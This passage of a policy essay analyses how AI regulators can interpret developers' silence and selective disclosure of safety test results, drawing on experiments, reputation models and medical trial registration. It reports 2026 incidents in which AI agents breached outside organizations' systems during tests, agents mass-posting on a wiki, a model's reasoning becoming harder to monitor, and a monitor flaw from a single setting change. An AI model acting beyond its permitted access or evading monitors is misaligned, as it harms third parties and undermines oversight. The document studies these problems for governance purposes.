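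These examples assume that every developer wants to look safer. Hagenbach and Perez (2018), in *Communication with evidence in the lab*, compared games with different incentives using a graph, with arrows from each type of sender to the types it would gain from being mistaken for. When everyone wants to look safer, the arrows all run in one direction, and a skeptical reader can always find the worst sender who could have made a claim. If the arrows form a loop, there may be no such sender. For instance, a developer whose model is weak at hacking may want customers to think it is strong, while one whose model is strong may want the regulator to think it is weak. If either describes its model vaguely, the regulator can't tell whether to suspect a weak model or a strong one.

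In the experiment, senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed fully, and others used vague messages. Receivers took the evidence into account and did better in games without loops, while senders did better in games with them. Hagenbach and Perez could explain most of the behavior without assuming an equilibrium. Players behaved as if they ruled out plainly inferior moves, then any others that became plainly inferior as a result. I therefore trust the earlier models more for the direction of an effect than for its size.

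### Showing the better of two cards

In the simplest case of selective evidence, a sender can show one of two results. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) studied this case in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* with 192 students at the University of Nottingham, who each played 30 rounds.

In each round, the sender received two cards with values from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the values added up to at least 11. The sender made a claim about both cards, which could be false, and the receiver saw one card before accepting or rejecting the hand. Senders always wanted acceptance, while receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In half the sessions the sender chose which card to show, and in the other half the receiver chose which to check. The experiment tests how people select evidence, but it doesn't test how they interpret silence because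 the sender had to make a claim.

Senders who claimed a good hand and could choose which card to show showed the higher one 96% of the time. Among senders with a bad hand that included a card of 7 or more, 79% told the truth about that card and exaggerated the other. Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. For example, when receivers saw a 6, they accepted more than 40% of the hands that senders claimed were good, although they would have done better to reject them.

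Honesty hurt senders with bad hands, because receivers rejected more than 96% of the hands that senders admitted were bad. Yet in sessions where the sender chose the card, receivers accepted 68% of the bad hands that contained a card of 7 or more. All but 3 of the 96 senders misreported at least once.

The split between candid and strategic developers looks too simple. Senders described about a fifth of their bad hands truthfully, far more than the three consistently honest senders could account for. When senders chose the card, they told the truth about 24% of bad hands without a high card, but only 7% of bad hands with one. Many senders were honest in only some rounds, and they were less honest when a lie was more likely to work. If companies behave similarly, the candid share may vary from one test to another within the same company.

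Letting receivers choose which card to check made little difference to their decisions, which were right 78% of the time when they chose and 77% when the sender did. One reason is that receivers checked the higher claim in only 65% of cases, although it was more likely to be false.

A fixed rule would have worked better. Receivers would have been right 85% of the time if they had always checked the higher claim and accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and the card was as claimed and at least 7. When the sender chose the card, receivers would have been right 82% of the time if they had accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and showed a card of at least 7. Glazer and Rubinstein identified both rules as among the optimal rules for a receiver that can commit in advance. In theory, no rule can do better against a sender who responds to it perfectly, but these versions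 would have done especially well here because they also made use of the senders' occasional honesty.

The gap remained even though receivers saw both cards after every round. They became only slightly stricter during the first few rounds and showed no further trend.

### Films, salad dressings and restaurants

Laboratory players have little at stake and little time to learn, so evidence from markets is useful too. Researchers can test how buyers interpret a seller's silence if they can find out how good that seller's product is.

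Film studios usually show a new film to critics before it opens, but sometimes withhold one they expect critics to dislike. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Critics reviewed the withheld films after release, so the researchers could use those reviews to measure quality. The withheld films were worse than average, but earned roughly 10% to 30% more at American box offices than their quality and other features would predict. Audiences also seemed disappointed by them, which suggests some people had not taken the missing reviews as a warning.

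However, the studios chose which films to withhold from critics, and part of the extra revenue could come from choosing films whose audiences don't read reviews anyway. If withholding was this profitable, it is also odd that studios did it so rarely. Unlike the senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment, studios may have underestimated how favorably their audience would judge a film without reviews.

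Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, examined salad dressings sold in New York supermarkets before and after the United States required nutrition labels. Before the change, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content. If unraveling had been complete, only the fattiest would have lacked a label.

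The fattiest salad dressings lost market share once every dressing had to carry a label. This shows that mandatory disclosure can give buyers new information even in a market where manufacturers could already have proven their claims cheaply. It doesn't by itself show that shoppers had been naive, because even a shopper who correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings couldn't have known which ones had the most fat.

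Evidence from restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, suggests that silence is not always bad news. In 2011 the county introduced hygiene grades that restaurants could choose whether to disclose. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* (2018) that only 58% of inspections led to a published grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose them. But among restaurants that earned an A, the cleanest disclosed less often than those that barely qualified.

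Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades to show that they didn't need them, while the weaker A restaurants and the better B ones disclosed theirs to stand out from those below them. This can work only if diners have some other sign of quality. A well-regarded AI developer might leave out a routine test result for the same reason, and a regulator that assumed the worst would then misjudge it. I think this is less likely for dangerous capabilities, because outsiders have few other ways to judge them.

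### A market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people use incomplete information about AI systems. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions. They judged whether images showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected participants to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

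The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems, depending on the group. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for one in three bad ones. A seventh group, with nine bad systems in its pool, also saw a data-quality label that identified every bad system. This group had 30 people, and the other six had 50 each.

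The accuracy label helped participants choose better AI systems, but it didn't lead them to use AI more often. Participants could earn up to 300 coins in each set of ten decisions. The label raised average earnings by 36 coins when there were three bad systems and by 24 when there were six. With nine bad systems the gain was 8 coins, which could have been due to chance.

The label becomes less useful as bad systems become more common, even though the same proportion of them get a high score. With three bad systems, seven of the eight high-scoring systems are good. With six bad systems, four of the six high scorers are good, and with nine, only one of the four is. In that last case, a randomly chosen high-scoring system would be right about 34% of the time, so most participants would do better to rely on themselves, but many still used the AI systems. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake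 if it judged a passed test only by how rarely unsafe models pass it and ignored how common unsafe models are.

Participants also underused conclusive evidence. Those who could identify a good system with certainty handed over only 58% of their decisions, which cost them 147 coins on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. More disclosure therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will act on it.

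The experimenters decided what participants saw, so no seller had the chance to hide anything. The study tests how people use partial evidence, but not whether they become suspicious when someone withholds evidence.

### What carries over to a regulator

An AI regulator has more expertise than a student or a filmgoer and can spend weeks on a report. This should help it recognize vague claims and selective evidence, but expertise may not be enough when the evidence is uncertain. Erlei and colleagues cite two studies of doctors who received advice from AI systems. Endoscopists combined the advice with their own judgment rationally. Radiologists made better decisions when the AI's advice was certain but failed to update their judgments properly when it was uncertain. Neither group faced a sender who was trying to mislead them.

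Regulators also deal with the same few developers repeatedly, but this can help them only if they later learn what silent developers were hiding. Repeated feedback of this kind seems to have made Jin and colleagues' receivers more skeptical. An AI regulator may never get such feedback, because a dangerous ability can go unnoticed for years if nobody tries to use it. It also sees only a handful of major releases each year. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants without labels barely improved their estimates of how many systems were bad over 30 decisions, even though they learned whether each answer was correct.

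People tend to be less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion would reflect badly on them. A regulator that has praised a company's earlier reports might therefore be slow to conclude that the company is hiding something in the latest one.

Lobbying could have the same effect even if the regulator interprets silence correctly. Developers decide what to hide based on how the regulator treats silence, not on what it privately believes. Suppose the regulator knows that models whose developers stay silent average 0.17 but, under political pressure, restricts them as lightly as if they averaged 0.33. Developers will then conceal as many results as they would from a regulator that corrected only halfway, and candid developers will face the same penalty.

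## Can a developer's record of candor be trusted?

A single report rarely shows whether a developer is candid, even if the developer admits some failures in it. But developers acquire reputations over several years of reports, and a strategic developer has a reason to protect its own.

*Reputation management and the disclosure of earnings forecasts* (Beyer and Dye, 2012) studies managers who decide in each period whether to publish a forecast of their firm's earnings. A *forthcoming* manager publishes every forecast he receives, just as a candid developer publishes all its test results. A *strategic* manager publishes only when it serves his interests. He cares about both the firm's share price and his reputation, which is the probability investors assign to his being forthcoming. Investors revise this probability each time he publishes a forecast or stays silent.

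### Why bad news improves a reputation

In the running example, suppose the tested share *q* is 0.75 and the regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or strategic. It treats silence as a result of 0.39. If strategic developers ignored their reputations, they would publish results above 0.39 and hide the rest. The regulator would then revise its opinion of the developer as follows.

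| What the developer does | Chance that it is candid |
|---|---|
| Publishes a result above 0.39 | 50%, as before |
| Says nothing | 32% |
| Publishes a result below 0.39 | 100% |

Candid and strategic developers both publish good news, so publishing it doesn't change a developer's reputation for candor. Publishing bad news improves that reputation, because only a candid developer would do so.

A strategic developer can exploit this. Suppose it cares equally about the regulator's estimates of its current model and its next one. The next model's estimate will average 0.594 if the regulator becomes sure that the developer is candid, but 0.516 if the developer stays silent now. Publishing a result of 0.35 therefore lowers the current estimate by about 0.04 but raises the next one by about 0.08 on average.

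Beyer and Dye find that this incentive can be strong enough for managers to disclose even their most negative forecasts. They also find that the share price after a silence rises as managers care more about their reputations. Similarly, if strategic developers in the running example published everything above 0.2, fewer silent developers would be hiding something, and the regulator would read silence as 0.41 instead of 0.39.

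### How a good reputation helps a developer hide

A reputation for candor is valuable to a strategic developer mainly because it makes the regulator less suspicious of silence. In the running example, the regulator's estimate for a silent developer is 0.33 if it knows that the developer is strategic, but 0.5 if it is sure that the developer is candid.

The regulator may also be slow to notice that a developer is strategic. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the developer is candid, and strategic developers hide any result worse than what the regulator would infer from silence. One report that omits the result lowers the probability to 79%, a second to 62% and a third to 42%. A regulator that sees a few major releases a year could need most of a year to conclude that the developer is probably strategic. If it started out certain that the developer was candid, it would remain certain however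 many reports omitted the result.

Kellogg Insight quotes Dye on an extreme case, the investment manager Bernie Madoff. Dye says Madoff's excellent reputation among investors made his fraud easier to carry out and allowed it to grow so large.

Developers that intend to hide results have the most to gain from looking candid. In the running example, the regulator's next estimate for a strategic developer is 0.08 higher on average if the regulator thinks the developer is candid than if the developer has just been silent. For a candid developer the difference is only 0.03, because looking candid helps it only when it has no result to publish. Beyer and Dye find a similar pattern. As managers care more about their reputations, those likely to behave strategically in the future publish more forecasts now, while those likely to be forthcoming publish fewer. An unusually frank report could therefore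 come from a company that is building trust to use later.

### Candid in one period, strategic in another

Beyer and Dye first assumed that each manager was either always forthcoming or always strategic. They expected strategic managers to publish every forecast above some cutoff, and managers who cared about their reputations to choose a lower cutoff. But this assumption about cutoffs sometimes led to a contradiction, because managers with news just below the cutoff would want to publish it.

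The running example has the same problem. Suppose the regulator expects strategic developers to hide everything below 0.375. A strategic developer with a result of 0.37 would lose less than 0.02 now by publishing, but it would gain almost 0.08 next time because the regulator would take it for a candid developer. So it would publish, and the regulator's expectation would be wrong. A lower cutoff doesn't work either, because a strategic developer just above it would get no special credit for publishing and would rather hide its result.

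In this example, the regulator's beliefs can match developers' behavior only if strategic developers are unpredictable about publishing. Those with results between about 0.31 and 0.38 would publish some of the time, and less often the worse the result. A published result of 0.35 would then raise the chance that the developer is candid from 50% to 77%.

Beyer and Dye changed the assumption instead. In their final model, a manager can be forthcoming in one period and strategic in the next, and managers differ in how likely they are to be forthcoming. Dye told Kellogg Insight that this made the model consistent and matched their intuition about how managers behave. The change makes a good record less reassuring. If the regulator knows that a developer is candid 80% of the time, it should still read the developer's next silence as 0.44, because the developer may be strategic this time.

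The final model also predicts that strategic managers are less likely to imitate forthcoming ones when investors are more uncertain about managers' reputations. This is surprising, since a single disclosure usually changes an uncertain opinion more than a settled one. If the prediction holds for AI, concern for reputation would do the least to make developers candid while regulators are still getting to know them. Some managers in the model always try to change their reputations, while others disclose without considering how it will affect their reputations.

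### Who disclosed what in 2026

In 2026, several developers' models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during testing. Regulators can use the companies' accounts of these incidents to compare how quickly each one reported bad news and what prompted the report.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Nobody had reported the breaches before then, and O'Neill and Ghaffary point out in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organizations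 had noticed them.

Anthropic's first account of the incidents was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization, Anthropic found some that its search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and withdrew part of its original explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

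Google took longer to go public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during tests by the security firm Irregular, which had also been involved in Anthropic's incidents. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the events on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports that Google said it had notified the three companies and federal authorities.

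Google said it did not announce the incidents because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognized a real company. It compared the episode to a "bug bounty" program, in which researchers find security flaws and report them to the owners. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, objected that the important fact was that models were carrying out real attacks outside their limits. Google's explanation is also a little puzzling, because even a strategic company would have had a reason to publicize the case if it thought the public would agree that Gemini had "acted appropriately". Perhaps Google considered the case too minor to announce, or expected the public to side with Cable.

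OpenAI's most closely documented delay concerns Australia. On 19 June, local time, one of its agents gained access to a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) indicate that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, when it wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the message.

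OpenAI apologized to Australians after the Prime Minister made the breach public in late September (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

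Anthropic's experience gives some support to OpenAI's reason, because a quick public account can contain mistakes. But a company needs far fewer facts to warn an affected organization than to explain why its model misbehaved. Anthropic sent its warnings three days after it identified the incidents, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to send a warning after it recorded the Australian incident.

Outside researchers had also exposed an incident in which OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers published their findings on 4 September and that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident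 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI replied that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. That is partly true of the rules in force. The Next Web observes that the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident fits neither category neatly. The European Commission had received a report on the incident by 7 September but would not say when it arrived, according to Fortune (2026), so it may have known about the incident before the public did.

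OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents on 16 September, with six previously undisclosed examples. This fits Beyer and Dye's prediction that managers known for withholding bad news will publish some to repair their reputations, but a company that had decided to change might do the same. The regulator would have to watch what OpenAI reports later to tell which explanation is right.

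OpenAI also disclosed that the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Fortune reports that this reasoning reveals substantially less. Outsiders would have struggled to establish this unwelcome fact, so the disclosure is better evidence of candor than an admission that follows a newspaper's questions.

The statement also affects how a regulator should read OpenAI's later reports. A company that learns less from a model's reasoning may miss more misbehavior and so have nothing to report. With a candid share of one half, if this lowered the tested share from 0.75 to 0.55, the regulator should read OpenAI's silence as leniently as a small developer's, and the regulator's expected loss would rise from 0.031 to 0.047.

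### Disclosure under pressure

A developer that expects an incident to become public anyway gives up little by disclosing it first. The figures below are invented to show how much this matters. A developer knows about an incident, and the regulator initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be candid or strategic. Candid developers report the incident within 15 days 90% of the time, and practical problems delay them the rest of the time. Strategic developers report it that quickly 10% of the time if they think discovery is unlikely, and 70% of the time if they think it is likely.

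| What the developer did | Chance that it is candid |
|---|---|
| Reported within 15 days, discovery unlikely | 90% |
| Reported within 15 days, discovery likely | 56% |
| Did not report within 15 days, discovery unlikely | 10% |
| Did not report within 15 days, discovery likely | 25% |

Prompt disclosure is strong evidence of candor when nobody else was likely to find out, and weak evidence otherwise.

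Anthropic's July disclosure falls between the first two rows. The affected organizations it could reach had not noticed anything, so they were unlikely to expose the incidents. But OpenAI's announcement had drawn attention to such incidents, and Irregular worked for several companies that might have found the same fault. Outside pressure also explains why Anthropic looked for incidents when it did. The fourth incident was more likely to become known, since METR was about to receive Anthropic's transcripts. But Anthropic had agreed to give METR that access, and a company determined to hide its incidents would have had good reason to avoid doing so.

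Google's confirmation earns it little credit because a newspaper already had the story. Its earlier silence counts against it only to the extent that a candid company would have considered the incidents worth announcing. Its notices to the three companies and the authorities also matter, but their dates are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google sent them before the newspaper asked questions.

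The Australian case is mixed evidence of OpenAI's candor. Jason Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia. A purely strategic company would have had little reason to write. But OpenAI was slow, and it sent the notice five days after publicly admitting that it had kept quiet about the wiki. By October it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age.

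OpenAI was more forthcoming about some incidents than others within a single summer, and Beyer and Dye's final model allows for such variation. These cases are far too few to estimate how often any company is candid, but they suggest that a regulator should not treat candor as a fixed trait or assume that a company open with victims will be equally open with the public.

The severity of what a company admits matters too. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI described misaligned actions by an internal model, including some that its new monitoring system had failed to catch. OpenAI judged all the missed actions in its small test to be low-severity. Admitting them does a company little harm, so it is weaker evidence of candor than admitting an intrusion into another organization's systems.

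### Incidents missing from the record

Undiscovered incidents can make a strategic developer look candid. Suppose Cedar, the strategic developer, has had ten incidents. It promptly discloses two that were about to become public and hides the other eight. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering each hidden incident, there is a 43% chance that they discover none. Cedar then appears to have reported every incident it had. Alder, the candid developer, reports ten of its own, so it appears to have had five times as many incidents as Cedar.

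The chance of discovery may well be low. Neither of the organizations Anthropic could reach had detected its models, and Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. The incidents that became public in 2026 are only those that companies chose to report or that researchers or journalists happened to find, so regulators can't infer from them what share of all incidents developers disclosed.

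Some incidents are also missing because the developer never found them. Anthropic's July review covered only runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, so it missed the incident from January. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data.

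Developers with larger searches will tend to find more incidents, and candid ones will report more. A company that reports none may have safe models, a poor search or something to hide. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had looked for similar access to Australian government systems and found none. That statement is stronger evidence than silence because Anthropic has published the size and method of its search, although its first search missed an incident.

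### Scoring developers' transparency

Published scores avoid the bias toward well-known incidents, because researchers ask the same questions about every company. They measure something different, though.

The broadest measure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering information a company could disclose about its models or conduct. The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before.

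Some of the fall may come from changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the four, xAI and Midjourney, each scored only 14. A lower average therefore doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive.

The differences between companies are more useful to a regulator than the average. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, because no industry-wide incentive explains the pattern. This is a reason to judge each company separately instead of assuming that all are equally likely to be candid. But the index covers many subjects besides dangerous capabilities, including training data and environmental impact. A company could be open about these and still hide a failed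 safety test.

Another assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), looks at what developers promise. It scores 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise considerably more without inventing new practices. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

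Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment and that a company's written commitments may not reflect what it does. A careful company could score low because it wrote little down, and a high score does not show that a company keeps its promises or reports its failures. So although Anthropic's top score is consistent with its quick disclosure in July, it does not confirm that the company is candid.

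Vague commitments also make it harder to build any record. Many of the policies say that a company "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate", so outsiders often can't tell whether the company kept its word. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer with a vague framework probably risks less under that law than one that promises specific tests.

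## What can a regulator do to expose concealment?

Cedar can hide its 30 escapes because the regulator doesn't know whether Cedar ran the test. A regulator can try to find out which results exist, or it can make hiding them riskier for the developer. A strategic developer will look for a way around either approach.

In the running example, where three quarters of developers have a result and half are candid, the regulator's expected loss is 0.031. If the regulator always knew which developers had results, unraveling would lead all of those developers to disclose them. The regulator would then be uncertain only about untested models, and its expected loss would fall to 0.021. Reducing the loss further would require more testing, and so a duty to test.

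### Finding out which results exist

With a fixed list of required tests, the regulator knows what every report should contain. In the earlier example with 20 standard tests, a developer would have passed a missing test half the time. If every developer must run all 20, a missing result is one the developer is hiding, so the regulator can count it as a failure.

Developers will then train their models for the listed tests. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated this problem for general benchmarks. Six simulated companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Each benchmark rewards a different mix of six abilities, which the companies learn from their scores. When the evaluator kept the questions and their weights private, scores moved closer to users' actual satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. Dave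 and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it provides little evidence about dangerous abilities. Still, a regulator could publish the topics of its tests and keep the questions secret. This would make it harder for developers to train for the tests, but outside researchers could no longer check the quality of the questions.

Advance registration also covers tests that the regulator never thought to require. Before running a test, the developer files a plan with an outside body, specifying the model version, the tools, the time per attempt, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If Cedar registers ten batches of 100 attempts and publishes one, the regulator can see that nine are missing.

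Cedar's obvious response is to run the test privately first and register it only if the result is good. If half of the strategic developers with results can do this, registration still lowers the share of all developers concealing a result from 14.5% to 8%, and the regulator's expected loss from 0.031 to 0.027. If all of them can, registration achieves nothing. The regulator could require developers to register their main tests before training starts, when there is no model to test privately, and let auditors compare the register with records of computer use.

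A signed statement of completeness is cheaper. In it, a senior executive declares that the company has reported every test of a certain kind that it ran on a model. Dogwood can truthfully sign a statement that it ran no escape test, which finally distinguishes it from Cedar, which did run one. Cedar must publish its result, refuse to sign or lie. If no company lied, the regulator's expected loss would fall to 0.021, because the signed statements would supply what Milgrom's version of unraveling assumes.

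Cedar might instead call the damaging run "exploratory", have a contractor carry it out, or keep it from the executive who signs. The signed statement should therefore cover contractors, earlier versions of the model and informal runs. But even a candid company like Alder could sign a broad statement that turns out to be false. Anthropic's first search of its test runs in July, for example, missed an incident. It would be fairer to ask the executive to describe the search and declare that the company has reported everything it found.

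### What registration did in medicine

Medicine has much more experience with registration than AI does. Drug companies that want approval in the United States must file their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency knows about trials that never reach a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials filed with the FDA, covering 12 antidepressants, with the published literature.

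| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor reading the journals would have found that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA counted 51%. The 11 unfavorable trials that were published as positive matter as much here as the 22 that were not published. A register that recorded only that a trial existed would not have exposed those 11. The FDA could catch them because it also had the original plans, which set out how the researchers would measure success.

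Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their trials and main measures in advance, only 2 did. This fits the idea that researchers had previously chosen their main measure after seeing the data. However, ordinary treatment had also improved over those decades, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two explanations.

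Registration is less effective for AI tests than for drug trials. A large drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, so a company can hardly run it in secret to see how it turns out. An AI developer can run an escape test in an afternoon. The developer can also alter the model the next day, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

A sloppy escape test also tends to miss a real danger, which helps the developer, whereas a sloppy drug trial tends to miss a real benefit, which hurts the company that paid for it. An AI register therefore has to record how hard the testers will try, and someone has to judge whether that is hard enough.

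### What random audits change

An auditor can search a developer's records for unreported results. Suppose audits make a strategic developer expect to lose 0.1 on the safety scale if it conceals a result. This could be a 10% chance of a penalty worth 1, the full distance between the regulator's worst and best estimates. As with the losses from concealment discussed earlier, the developer now hides only results below *t* = *a* − 0.1.

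With *q* at 0.75 and *c* at 0.5, untested developers are 25% of the total, and 37.5% are both tested and strategic. The reading of silence is therefore

*a* = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.375*t* × *t*/2) / (0.25 + 0.375*t*)

Combining the two equations gives *t* = 0.292 and *a* = 0.392. The table gives the results for other penalties. These figures are calculated from the running example, not published estimates, and exclude anything the auditors discover themselves.

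| Expected penalty for concealment | Developers conceal results below | Share of all developers concealing | Reading of silence, *a* | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 14.5% | 0.39 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 11.0% | 0.39 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 7.7% | 0.41 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 4.8% | 0.43 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | none | 0% | 0.50 | 0.021 |

A penalty of 0.1 cuts concealment by about a quarter but hardly helps the regulator. It leads developers with results between 0.29 and 0.39 to disclose them, but the regulator was already estimating those developers at 0.39, so its estimates were already close. A developer with a result of 0.05 still gains 0.34 by hiding it and expects to lose only 0.1. Under weak audits, therefore, developers disclose the mildest bad results and the most dangerous models stay hidden. Most of the benefit comes as the penalty approaches 0.5, when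 developers disclose the worst results.

The penalty could instead depend on how much the developer gained from concealment. Kartik and colleagues mention a model by Dye in which damages are proportional to how much a buyer overpaid. If expected damages are smaller than that gain, every result below 0.39 stays hidden, just as it would without audits. Once expected damages match the gain, no developer has a reason to hide anything.

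Discovery can also be slow. Kartik and colleagues cite the case of Honda, which the US road safety agency fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. An AI developer would have replaced its models many times in that period.

Auditors should visit some developers that published good results as well as silent ones, because Cedar may have published the best of ten batches. They also have to keep going when they find little, because the prospect of a penalty deters concealment. A thorough audit of a silent developer would uncover a hidden result 37% of the time without penalties, but only 16% of the time with an expected penalty of 0.3. A regulator that judged its audits by what they uncovered might therefore cut them back when they were working.

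A strategic developer can respond to audits by keeping fewer records, moving sensitive tests to a contractor, or not running them. Audits therefore need rules about what developers must record and how long they must keep those records.

### Assessors inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has kept and chooses to show. An *embedded assessment* gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the company's offices. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but currently unfeasible. A year later, a researcher from METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

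*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw found during that visit. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, so the system was much less likely to check that activity. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed this. Evaluators on site can also compare the company's documents with what its engineers tell them, which makes it harder for the company to leave something out.

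A second assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, shows the limits of such access. The investigators, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, depended on OpenAI for both their evidence and their tools. They planned two days on site and needed six. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, but couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the computing cost about $400,000. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of State Senator Jerry McNerney's office, OpenAI supplied that computing for free, and the model that did the reading came from the same family as the attackers.

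A developer that can decide when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good report, as Charnock and colleagues note. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to tidy up. Reviews that follow a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities come at more useful moments, but often only the developer knows that such an event has happened. Unannounced visits show normal conditions, as they do in food inspection, but they are expensive to arrange when each visitor needs vetting, a company laptop and supervision. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators stay permanently, which removes the need to schedule visits. But people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticize each other. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could review the findings, and that evaluators could wait before taking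 a job with a company they have assessed.

Publication rules can undo all this. Charnock and colleagues discuss agreements that let a developer block the findings, as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the visit. Otherwise, Cedar could block a bad report and look like a company that had never hosted evaluators. When everyone knows that evaluators came and that Cedar blocked their report, there is no innocent explanation for the silence, and the regulator can assume the worst.

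Charnock and colleagues prefer detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and the evaluators would say whether the removed passages affected their conclusions. Developers worry that such reports will expose trade secrets or provide evidence for lawsuits. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing to be assessed.

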